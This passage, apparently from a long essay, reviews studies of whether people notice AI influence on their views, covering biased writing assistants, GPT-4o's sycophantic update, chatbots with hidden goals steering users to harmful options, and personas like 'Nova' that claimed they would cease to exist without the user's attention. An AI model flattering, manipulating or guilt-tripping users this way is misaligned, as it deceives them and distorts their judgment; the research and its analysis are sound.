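Some people in these experiments may have noticed more than they admitted. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) that the standard method cannot detect this, because it counts only what people report. A person who suspects a trick might be too polite to accuse the researcher, or might not care enough to mention it.

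Researchers tested 64 people in two experiments, one using photographs of scenes and the other using faces. Each person chose between the pictures in 30 pairs, and for eight of those pairs a computer program later displayed the picture they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Their pupils widened more when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they said anything about it. When the researchers asked afterwards, people also identified swaps they had not mentioned at the time.

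Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are much less blind to their own choices than earlier studies suggested. The later admissions are good evidence that people sometimes notice a swap without saying so at the time. The pupil data are harder to interpret, because a person can be briefly surprised without knowing why. Dividing the results by what people had reported also left small groups. In the first experiment, only 11 people contributed pupil data for swaps they had never reported. The experiments also used pictures on a screen, and people may remember a picture's appearance better than an opinion's wording.

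Rieznik and colleagues similarly found that people felt less confident in political answers the online program had altered than in their own, even when they didn't correct the altered ones. But the program always moved an altered answer to a mild position just across the midpoint, and people may simply be less confident in mild answers.

Wu found several degrees of awareness. About 40% of his participants showed some sign that they had noticed something, and nine people who had not objected to any swap could describe the trick in a questionnaire at the end. Others accepted the swapped reply but justified it with reasons that fitted their original choice. Wu says the difference between hidden awareness and none doesn't matter to a company collecting ratings, because the company records the wrong preference either way. The difference matters a great deal to Ruth, because she can learn to stop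 and check if she has a faint sense that a summary of her views is off, but needs outside help if she has no such sense.

People can also correct a changed answer without suspecting that someone changed it. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, another choice-blindness study, 54 people corrected 61% of the changes to their answers. Only eight of them suspected that anyone had interfered, and five of those suspected it only afterwards. The others who made corrections thought they had misread a statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Someone who explains a change this way recovers her opinion but is still just as vulnerable to the next change.

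Detection rates vary widely from study to study. *Depolarizing American voters* altered Americans' answers to political questions, and people corrected 12% of the changes in one experiment and 41% in another.

| Study | What the researchers altered | Share of changes that people caught or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | Choice between two AI replies | 9% |
| *Depolarizing American voters* | Political opinions, United States | 12% and 41% |
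| Hall and colleagues | Political opinions, Sweden | At most 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues | Political opinions, Argentina | 40% in person, 45% online |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions, Sweden | 44% and 50% |
| *Self-delivered misinformation* | Answers to a questionnaire | 61% |

The researchers altered different things, in different ways, and counted different responses as noticing, so these figures don't measure a single ability. In the online experiment in Argentina, for example, people counted as having noticed if they wanted to change the altered answer. But in every study, people missed a substantial share of the changes, often within minutes of giving the original answer.

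### Opinions that arrive while writing

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues studied the same question with AI that people use for ordinary work. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), they asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text favouring one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished posts. The assistant affected what participants wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

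*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two large follow-up experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. Participants wrote about public issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote.

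Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that, in a survey after people wrote with the assistant, their attitudes had moved towards its side by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Even people who did not accept the suggested text moved. Reading similar text without autocomplete had a weaker effect, so the content of the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, and something about seeing them while writing also made a difference.

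*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, says that most participants were unaware of the suggestions' bias and influence. Many thought the suggestions were reasonable.

They may have been right about that, which helps explain why bias is hard to spot. Suppose Ruth has five good reasons to leave the hospital and five good reasons to stay. If an assistant gives her only the reasons to leave, she will find that each one is sound when she checks it. The bias lies in the reasons it leaves out, and she can't check those unless she thinks of them herself.

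*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, found that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had decided which ideas they would see. Its suggestions appeared to get writers thinking about ideas that fitted its side. The study does not establish cause and effect, but it offers a plausible account of how someone could reject a suggestion and still change her mind. If Ruth begins an email to her sister with "I've been thinking about", and the assistant proposes "how draining the ward has become", she may delete the words and write about the weather, but she has still spent a moment considering how draining the ward is.

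This account also helps explain why people did not feel influenced. They remembered weighing each idea and agreeing with it, which is hard for the person to tell apart from having reached the opinion alone.

### Why warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant might be biased, but their attitudes still shifted. Mor Naaman, the study's senior author, said in Scientific American that "nothing helped".

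Maynard had listed a warning among the things that should make people more vigilant towards AI. A warning may still do so in conversation, but it did not protect these writers. One possible reason is that a warning of this kind doesn't identify which thoughts to distrust. A warned participant wouldn't know how far, or in which direction, the assistant had moved her opinion. To correct for it, she would have to guess what she would have thought about the death penalty if she had written alone.

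Participants who were warned after the task learned how the assistant had tried to influence them, but they kept their new attitudes. This was in effect a test of whether people would accept a change in their opinions if they knew how it came about. Some may not have realised that the warning applied to them. Others may reasonably have thought that an argument against standardised tests was good regardless of its source. The survey cannot distinguish the two groups because both would give the same answers.

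In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) report an experiment in which people who had been warned noticed sooner, but not more often, that their choices had been swapped.

Both experiments used warnings about something that might happen. A friend who shows Ruth a passage where the assistant dropped one of her arguments gives her much more specific information. The failure of general warnings does not show that specific ones would fail too.

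### Small choices and a larger pattern

An experiment with faces suggests how people could know about each small influence on their judgment and still miss their combined effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy overall. After 150 rounds alone, they did 300 more in which they gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI with a built-in bias, and could then change their own. They switched about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed.

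Participants could see each switch happen, since they saw the AI's answer and pressed a button. But their own judgments also became more biased during the experiment, and a person could remember many switches without realising that most went the same way. Ruth could similarly remember accepting the assistant's advice about her pension, notice period and commute without counting how often it had favoured leaving.

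This suggests that whether people notice an influence depends partly on what they are asked. Ruth could truthfully say that the assistant had changed her mind, and give examples. But to say whether it had made her more willing to take risks, she would have to compare her current attitude to risk with her earlier one, which she can no longer observe.

### What an average can hide

When most participants in an experiment say that an AI did not influence them, some may be right. Suppose 100 people use a biased assistant. Half of them move one point towards its side and the rest don't move, so the average shift is half a point. Afterwards, 60 of the 100 say the assistant had no effect.

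Suppose 50 of 100 people change their opinions after using an AI, and 60 of the 100 say their opinions did not change. If the other 40 all did change, then 50 of the 60 denials are correct, and most of the people who changed know it. If none of those 40 changed, then nobody who changed noticed. The average shift and the share of denials are the same in both cases. A researcher can tell them apart only by comparing each person's report with a good estimate of how far that person's opinion moved.

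Wolfe and Williams come closer than most to measuring whether people notice their opinions changing, because they had an earlier answer from every student. Students who changed more also misremembered their starting point more, which counts against the idea that people overlook small changes but notice large ones. Even so, students on average remembered changing their opinions a little.

People could also underestimate every change and still know which of their views changed most. For example, Ruth's views on salary, security and hospital work might have moved by 0, 0.5 and 1 point, while she guesses 0, 0.1 and 0.2. She is badly wrong about the amounts, but she knows enough to look into her view on hospital work first. A study that asked her only whether the assistant had influenced her would miss this.

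The experiments with writing assistants are a limited guide to Ruth's month for other reasons too. Participants wrote for a short time on topics the researchers chose. They came from online pools of research participants and may have cared less about their answers than someone deciding where to work. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants biased, so the results show what a biased assistant can do but not how biased ordinary ones are. *Reactive Writers* likewise says its strongest implications are for systems that offer opinionated suggestions.

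Autocomplete puts words into a sentence that the user has already begun, so the finished thought can easily seem to be hers. In a chat, Ruth can see which lines the assistant wrote and can ask it to argue the other side. That might make her more aware of its influence than the people in these experiments were, at least on the first evening. But after a month she would have thirty conversations to remember instead of one, and she would have had time to repeat the assistant's points to other people as her own. Experiments that last one short session can't show which effect is stronger.

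### Who notices, and when

*Thinking About Thinking* (2026), a review of 108 studies of how well people understand their own thinking, concludes that people are rarely completely unaware of how they reach their decisions, but that their understanding may be incomplete, wrong or partly unconscious. This is less gloomy than the choice-blindness experiments alone would suggest. It is consistent with the experiences of Salamon, who noticed being irritated by ChatGPT's cadence, and davidad, who reported a change in his beliefs about goodness, though neither could be sure of having noticed everything.

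Some people in the experiments were better at noticing changes than others. In the park in Sweden, politically active people were more likely to catch reversals on current issues, such as email surveillance, than on abstract principles. They had probably argued about those issues before and knew what they usually said. If so, Ruth should be quicker to notice an odd opinion about drug safety, which she discusses at work every day, than one about how small companies raise money.

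People may also be more likely to correct a changed answer when they can attribute it to something other than their own mistake. *Depolarizing American voters* offers this as one explanation for the very different detection rates in its two experiments, though the experiments also differed in other ways. In one, the researchers used a magic trick to change answers on a paper survey, and people corrected only 12% of the changes. Answers on paper don't normally change, so people who found an unexpected one had to believe either that they held that opinion or that they had made several bad mistakes. In the other experiment, people answered on a computer, which they could suspect of malfunctioning, and they corrected 41%.

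Ruth can easily explain a missed appointment if her phone saved the wrong time, but she has no such explanation if her standards of evidence have slipped, so she may assume she has always thought what she thinks now. Learning about sycophancy would give her a possible explanation. That may help somewhat, but Naaman's team warned writers about bias and the writers' attitudes still shifted.

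## Whether an unusual or dramatic style makes influence easier to notice

To test directly whether an unusual style makes influence easier to notice, researchers could give some people an ordinary assistant and others an AI with a strange manner, with both AIs pushing the same opinions equally hard. They would then compare how much people's views changed with how much people thought they had changed. There is no known experiment of this kind. In the closest studies, researchers varied an AI's manner but didn't ask people whether their views had changed.

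Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 804 people to imagine being in a quarrel, for instance over household chores, in which most outsiders would blame them. Each person read an AI's reply saying they were in the right or in the wrong. Some replies were fairly impersonal, while others made the same points in the tone of a close friend. People who read an approving reply rated themselves about two points more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who read a disapproving one. The friendly tone did not affect that rating, but it slightly affected how moral people thought the AI was and how willing they were to use it again.

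In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of styles with eight chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Each had a different mix of optimism or pessimism, authority or submissiveness, and emotional or rational argument. The 360 participants saw the chatbots differently, but a chatbot's overall personality did not change their decisions about donating. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot found it less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give more.

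If these results carry over to Ruth, she could find an oracle ridiculous and still take its advice about the hospital. But a gloomy fundraiser and a chummy adviser are both familiar, so neither experiment shows how people respond to a voice that really surprises them.

### Spotting a bias without resisting it

The best experimental support for the central idea comes from *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025), in which 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, such as an unnecessarily expensive product. One version had only this goal, while another also had a list of established manipulation tactics, including false urgency and guilt.

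The researchers did not ask whether the AI had an ulterior motive, but some people mentioned one anyway. In financial decisions, 28.9% of people whose AI used manipulative tactics mentioned one, compared with 13.2% of those whose AI had only a hidden goal and none of those with a neutral AI. This suggests that more conspicuous methods make influence easier to notice. They didn't make it easier to resist, since people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative AI.

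The difference in noticing almost disappeared when the decisions were about emotional problems, at 9.7% and 8.1%. In those decisions, the AI relied less on urgency and more on making people feel good, which may explain the result, because people can easily mistake being made to feel good for kindness. If a theatrical AI mainly made Ruth feel wise and brave, its influence might be no easier to notice than a polite AI's.

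Recognising a bias doesn't seem to protect people from it in politics either. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Pan and colleagues (2024) had people discuss political questions with a chatbot that leaned liberal, conservative or neither way. Those who used a biased chatbot moved towards its side, even when they supported the other party. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, about half of them correctly said afterwards that the chatbot was biased, but they had moved just as far as the rest.

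Psychologists theorise that recognising a persuasive tactic should help people resist it, because they may reinterpret what the persuader is doing. People who expect persuasion also often prepare objections. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, point out that such awareness may change people's opinion of a message without changing how they respond to its arguments. In their experiment, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their views. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to adapt to the data. The researchers revealed this halfway through.

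Before the researchers told them, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive, on a seven-point scale, when it had the data. Their ratings were at least partly right, because across the whole study their opinions also moved further towards the chatbot's when it had the data. After the disclosure, their ratings fell and the difference between the two versions shrank to 0.33 points, but their opinions kept moving about as much as before. The disclosure may therefore have made them feel less persuaded than they were. But it always came before the third conversation, so the ratings may also have fallen because people were tired or bored by then, and 24 people are too few to be sure.

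A larger experiment also found that knowing the AI's purpose made little difference. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points out of 100 on average, and by 9.1 points among those who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. That gap could be due to chance, though the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Presenting the conversation as a debate did not noticeably weaken the effect either. These people had good reason to change their minds, so resisting the AI would not have helped them.

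Weak evidence suggests that challenging an AI helps. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports on 238 people who talked to a manipulative AI. Those who spent more of the conversation confronting it about its motives changed their beliefs slightly less, but confronting it was not reliably linked to whether their beliefs moved in the direction the AI pushed. People who confront a chatbot may also seldom change their minds anyway.

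### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. Within days, users were posting screenshots of it praising absurd or dangerous plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another signal that limited sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the small number of users who tried it beforehand had seemed to like it.

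This episode somewhat supports the idea that people become wary when an AI's manner changes sharply. ChatGPT had always been agreeable, and its users complained when it suddenly became much more so. But they could see the change in ChatGPT from a screenshot of one ridiculous compliment, without noticing any change in themselves.

The trial users' approval is more typical of what researchers find. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic AI's replies as better and trusted it more. People used the words "objective" or "fair" about as often for the sycophantic AI as for the other one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes other research in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased and came to think they were more intelligent and empathetic than average.

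The public can react quickly even if most individuals notice nothing. If an assistant had 100 million users and one in a thousand noticed that it had become too flattering, 100,000 people could complain, and the company would hear about it within hours. An individual user would still have a 99.9% chance of missing the change.

Asking the assistant wouldn't have helped her much. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions an example collected by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in which the flattering version of GPT-4o agreed with a user who told it that it was too agreeable.

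### Words that spread from AI into speech

ChatGPT has also affected how people talk. In 2024 Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development had ChatGPT edit human writing to find which words it tends to add. They then searched transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers began using several of these words, including "delve" and "meticulous", more often after ChatGPT's release.

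That is evidence that an AI's wording can spread into human speech, as the argument about traceable marks assumes. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had polished, which would put the words in their talks without changing their own vocabulary. To check for this, the researchers also studied less scripted speech, such as podcasts, and saw similar changes.

The studies could detect AI's influence on word choice because they compared a large amount of speech. A lecturer who used "delve" in two talks last year and three this year has no reason to suspect that influence. Speakers would notice far more easily if they picked up phrases from an AI that talked like an oracle, but the studies cannot show that anyone does notice, because nobody asked the speakers. The studies also tracked word use, which can change without any change in opinion.

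### Text that is hard to read

Base models often produce awkward or inconsistent text. If awkwardness made people think harder, such models might keep Ruth alert. A 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues seemed to show this effect. They gave students a short test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Students who got the test in faint, hard-to-read type made fewer mistakes, apparently because the effort of reading made them slow down.

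In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that hard-to-read type had no effect on how many problems people solved. It slowed people down slightly, but they didn't seem to use the extra time to think more carefully.

This removes one argument for giving AI a strange style, which is that anything hard to process makes people more critical. A strange voice might still help in some other way. Unlike faint type, which gives a reader no information about who wrote the question, an oracle's voice keeps reminding Ruth where its advice comes from.

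### Being absorbed in a story

Drama could also make people less critical. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments in which people read a disturbing story about a psychiatric patient who murders a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who became more absorbed in the story were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted it. When asked to circle anything in the text that seemed false, the more absorbed readers circled less. Telling readers the story was fiction did not reliably reduce its effect.

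Green and Brock called this absorption transportation. One explanation for its effect is that a person who is busy imagining a story has little attention left for arguing with it. If an oracle absorbed Ruth in this way, she could be eager to hear what it said next and less critical of it than of a bulleted list, even though she knew she was watching a performance.

Stories are not always more persuasive than facts. In one version of the experiment by Costello and colleagues, an AI instructed to persuade people without evidence or reasoning used anecdotes and metaphors instead, and people's confidence in their conspiracy theories fell by only 3.8 points. A defender of a dramatic style in AI can fairly cite this result, because it suggests that an AI is much less influential when it tells stories without facts.

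But a debate about whether the moon landings happened depends on evidence, and people expect to hear some. Ruth's choice depends partly on how she imagines the rest of her working life, and an anecdote could change that a good deal. The participants also heard stories about things other than themselves, whereas an oracle could spend thirty evenings telling Ruth a story in which she was the heroine.

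### People whom a dramatic AI drew in

Several people have described what happened when they, or someone they knew, talked to a dramatic AI. All of these reports are self-selected, because people write about conversations that upset their lives rather than ones that came to nothing. A commenter under Salamon's post similarly suspected that people who lose their grip after talking to language models are much louder about it than people who don't. The reports can show that something is possible and how it unfolded, but not how common it is.

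In 2023, a software engineer who had followed AI safety for years wrote that an AI had hacked his mind. He found the standard assistants bland and annoying, and he habitually double-checked what they told him. Then, on a service that let people create their own characters, he asked for an advanced AI called Charlotte that would act as the perfect girlfriend. He expected silly flattery, but the character talked about philosophy and answered his sarcasm with better sarcasm, which was what he most admired in people.

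Over several days he talked to Charlotte for hours at a time, decided that the character was a person in whatever sense he was, and began planning to build it a better memory. When the character asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment, he felt he was in the wrong. The character's influence on him ended when he restarted the conversation and the same description produced a character that boasted of having found a powerful way to manipulate people. This shocked him into looking back over what had happened to him.

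His story counts against the central idea, because he was careful with the ordinary assistant but careless with the dramatic character. It also partly supports the idea, since a sudden change in Charlotte's manner alerted him when days of steady strangeness had not.

Alterman, who writes about protecting people's minds from AI, describes a relative he calls Bob, who is over 60, has a background in robotics and runs investigations for a living. After a week of conversations with him, ChatGPT was claiming to be a self-aware being named Nova that would cease to exist if it lost his attention. Bob sensibly asked some friends to question it sceptically. ChatGPT stayed in character throughout, so the test did not weaken his belief.

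Alterman joined a call and at first argued with Nova too. Then he realised that addressing it by name was prompting it to go on being Nova. When he told it to drop the role, it explained in ChatGPT's usual voice that it had been generating a character to suit Bob. Bob was upset, and Nova immediately came back and agreed with him. Alterman finally had the model play one character after another, including a dim-witted one named Robert, who explained how Bob had been fooled. Seeing how easily the model could replace the strange character that had taken him in convinced Bob, as the argument about breaking the illusion would predict, but he needed someone else to arrange the demonstration.

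*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* describes many similar cases. Typically the chatbot chooses a name for itself, expresses gratitude for its awakening and tells the user that they are among the first to understand. Nova is a common choice. Bob might have learned a lot from discovering how many other people had a Nova, but to him the name made the chatbot seem like an individual.

The essay argues that models are very good at inferring what a user would like and supplying it. It quotes someone with no history of mental illness whose psychotic episode began about a week after they first used a chatbot. They had been asking the AI leading questions and supposing, as a sort of game, that it was conscious. They recognised what they had been doing only afterwards. In other cases a worried partner or child reported the change. These relatives found the talk of awakening alarming from the start,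 so the dramatic style made the influence obvious to them, but not to the person being influenced.

Strange text can also waste people's time in less serious ways. The commenter who thought the loudest cases were unrepresentative had once received a passage from Meta's language model LLaMA 2 in which a being called Mu explains that the universe already contains a model of itself. The commenter spent quite a few hours over several sessions pondering what it meant and using it for inspiration. None of the resulting ideas were useful, and the commenter decided that the passage only sounded insightful.

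Its obscurity helped it survive so long. Ruth can ask for the accounts if the assistant tells her that the company has enough cash for three years, but she has nothing to check if an oracle tells her that a ledger is a river that has forgotten the sea, and she may blame herself for not understanding. The commenter now wants any supposed insight to be concrete, specific and actionable. By this account, the tendency to overrate what models write wore off after enough promising leads disappointed.

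The effect might wear off more slowly in people who study models by immersing themselves in them. A reply to the commenter who worried about such people suggested how their judgment could become warped. Like a good listener, a model that builds closely on someone's words can express a pattern that only that person fully knows. The resulting text means a great deal to that person but very little to anyone else. If that is right, an investigator's excitement is weak evidence that the output is interesting, and showing it to someone who wasn't in the conversation is a much better test.

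### Noticing more and missing more

A dramatic style could help people notice a larger share of an AI's influence and still leave them with more unnoticed influence than a plain style would, if it also moves their views further. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| | Dramatic style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| How far people's views move | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| How much movement they report | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
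| Share of the movement they notice | 50% | 25% |
| Movement they do not notice | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

People who use the dramatic oracle notice twice as large a share of the change in their views, but they miss 0.5 points of change instead of 0.3. If Ruth could undo exactly the change she noticed, she would end up further from her original view with the oracle than with the assistant. With these shares, the oracle would leave her with less unnoticed change only if it moved her by less than 0.6 points in total, which is one and a half times as far as the assistant moved her.

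The result is different if noticing part of a change leads Ruth to look for the rest. Suppose she asks a friend to read her transcripts whenever she notices a change of at least 0.3 points, and the friend finds everything she missed. With the oracle, she would notice 0.5 points and ask the friend. With the assistant, she would notice only 0.1 and do nothing, so the 0.3 points she missed would remain. A style that changes people's views more could then be safer, provided that they act on what they notice. There is reason to doubt that they will, since some people recognised the political chatbot's bias and still shifted their views.

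### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could recruit 720 people to spend half an hour with an AI on three evenings a week for six weeks. Half would talk to an ordinary assistant and half to one that spoke like an oracle. Within each half, the AI would have a strong bias for 180 people and a weak bias for the other 180. Varying style and bias separately would let researchers tell which one made a difference.

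Each person would discuss six everyday questions with the AI, such as whether schools should ban phones. For each person, a computer would randomly choose three questions on which the AI would push one side, and the AI would treat the other three evenly. The two voices would have to use the same arguments. Cheng and colleagues partly achieved this by rewriting the same replies in a different tone, and judges could check it here by comparing plain summaries of the conversations. The study could also check that the AI behaved as intended. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did this for agreeing, neutral and challenging AIs, using both text analysis and participants' impressions.

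Everyone would rate their opinions at the start and again six weeks later, when they would also try to remember their first ratings. They would then name three questions on which they thought the AI had been one-sided, and the three on which they thought it had changed their opinion most. Asking both would separate noticing a bias in the AI from noticing a change in oneself. A fifth group would answer the surveys without using an AI, to show how much opinions and memories change over six weeks anyway.

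Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that a chatbot could shift people's moral judgments and that the shifts lasted at least two weeks. They concluded that people were unaware of the influence because they rated this chatbot as no less likeable and no more convincing than a neutral one. But a person can like a chatbot and still know that it changed her mind, so researchers would need to ask about awareness directly.

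Someone guessing at random would correctly name 1.5 of the three pushed questions on average. Suppose people who used the assistant averaged 1.7 and people who used the oracle averaged 1.9. If the scores varied about as much as random guesses do, with a variance of 0.45, then by the usual formula an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 2 × 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.2², or about 177 people per group, so each group has 180.

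The results would support the central idea if people who used the oracle were better at identifying the questions on which it had changed their opinions, and did not miss more change in total. If they were better only when the bias was strong, an unusual style would do little to help people notice gradual drift. The oracle's style might also help them recognise which questions it was one-sided about without helping them notice where their own opinions had changed.

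### Once the voice becomes familiar

Over six weeks, a person can get used to an AI that talks like an oracle. A third commenter under Salamon's post had run a similar experiment to see whether it was possible to become irrationally attached to an AI on purpose. The commenter gave a language model a name and a cute anime face that changed expression every five seconds, and talked to it every day. After about a week, the commenter had a gut feeling that something about it was real, even though the face was obviously artificial and the commenter had chosen it knowing that such faces are designed to appeal to people. This is another self-selected report, but it suggests how quickly a person can get used to an odd companion.

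Ordinary chatbots are also becoming more dramatic with some users. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, found highly dramatic language in seven participants' chats. One chatbot told its user to take control or stay stuck, and added, "Your move." The researchers compare this to the language of self-help books and advertising. If assistants commonly talk like that, Ruth will have no reason to treat a dramatic line as a warning.

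The proposed experiment could test the effect of familiarity by giving everyone six new questions after three weeks and switching the AI's voice for half of each group. This would require about twice as many people. Participants would rate each week how odd the AI seemed, but researchers would save the questions about influence for the end to avoid making participants suspicious.

If strangeness itself helps people notice influence, those who moved from the assistant to the oracle should notice it more than those who stayed with the assistant, and those who moved from the oracle to the assistant should notice it less than those who stayed with the oracle. If people respond mainly to a change of style, both groups that switched should notice more for a while, even the one that returned to an ordinary assistant. The reaction to GPT-4o and the end of the affair with Charlotte both fit the second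 explanation. If that explanation is right, Ruth would gain more by changing her AI's style every week or two than by keeping an oracle.

The researchers would also have to follow up with the people who quit. Many would probably find the oracle unbearable and leave in the first week, and the ones who stayed would be those who enjoyed using it.

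## Whether dependence on AI weakens a person's own judgment

Ruth can only notice an AI's influence if she can still judge what it tells her. Some researchers think that relying on AI weakens this ability. Their studies measure several different things, though people often group them under terms like "deskilling" and "overreliance".

Relying on an AI assistant can cause several problems, which don't always occur together. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant what her pension will be worth if she leaves the hospital. She might accept a wrong figure, or believe she could have worked it out herself when she couldn't. If the app went down, she might make a mistake she wouldn't have made a year earlier. Or she might do the sums well alone but feel too anxious to decide anything without talking to the assistant. Copying one wrong answer wouldn't necessarily mean she had lost a skill, and she might miss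 the assistant on a bad evening but still judge its advice well.

### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report the most detailed experiments on deferral. In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven puzzles similar to the bat-and-ball problem. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and a confident wrong answer to the others.

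People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. People who could use a chatbot got 71% right when it was set to give correct answers and 32% right when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it for about half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than the people working alone, by about 12 points out of 100.

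Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a separate task, such as arithmetic, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because people often give the same wrong answers to these puzzles without it. People working alone got 54.2% wrong, and people with a faulty chatbot got 68.5% wrong, a difference of 14.3 percentage points. If the chatbot affected answers only when people opened it, which they did for 52.8% of the puzzles where it was faulty, then it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of the cases where they opened it (14.3 divided by 52.8). Some of the people who followed it may also have been mistaken without surrendering their judgment, because they read its explanation carefully and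 found it convincing.

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who could use it got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. Correct advice helped them more than wrong advice hurt them. On these puzzles, access to a chatbot would have raised people's scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Deferring to a chatbot can therefore make a person more accurate, but her accuracy then depends on how good the chatbot is.

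People can also learn to defer more selectively. In another of the experiments, with 450 people online, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and found out after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without the payments and feedback, and they followed correct advice slightly more often. Ruth has a stronger reason to be careful than a small payment, but nobody regularly tells her which of the assistant's points were mistaken.

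Shaw and Nave also suggest that an AI's answer might make people think harder if it violates their expectations or is difficult to process. This would support the case for an unusual style. But they did not test the idea, and hard-to-read print did not make people better at similar puzzles.

Another kind of deferral is harder to see because the person would otherwise have given no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had money at stake. The paper leaves open whether they trusted the AI, whether having an answer in front of them made committing to one feel easier, or whether the AI's fluency removed doubt that would have made them pause. This matters for Ruth because "I don't know" may be the right answer to whether the software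 company will survive. But the researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong. If an AI is usually right, it is often reasonable to take its answer instead of giving none.

These experiments show how people perform with an AI available, but the participants might have judged the next puzzle as well as ever without the chatbot.

### Misjudging one's own competence

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people solved an average of 9.5 of the same problems without help, so ChatGPT probably improved participants' scores.

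People who do badly on such tests without AI usually overestimate themselves the most, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. This effect disappeared when people used AI, and people at every level overestimated their scores. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. This fits Maynard's suspicion that sophisticated users can be more vulnerable in some respects.

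Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release about the finished research, reports that most people sent ChatGPT only one message per problem, often just the question pasted in, even though they could earn extra money by judging their performance accurately. The research also includes a second experiment with 452 people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of work on AI and self-assessment, reports that they overestimated their scores too.

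Participants may have mainly overestimated ChatGPT. They guessed that it would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it solved 13.7 on average. Anyone who believed that and mostly copied its answers would expect a high score. When Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how many problems they would have solved without AI, their average guess was 11.6, well below the score they claimed with it. That was still higher than the earlier group's 9.5, but those were different people, and people commonly overrate themselves with or without AI. The experiment therefore shows that people misjudge what they achieve with AI, but not that using AI makes them misjudge what they could do alone.

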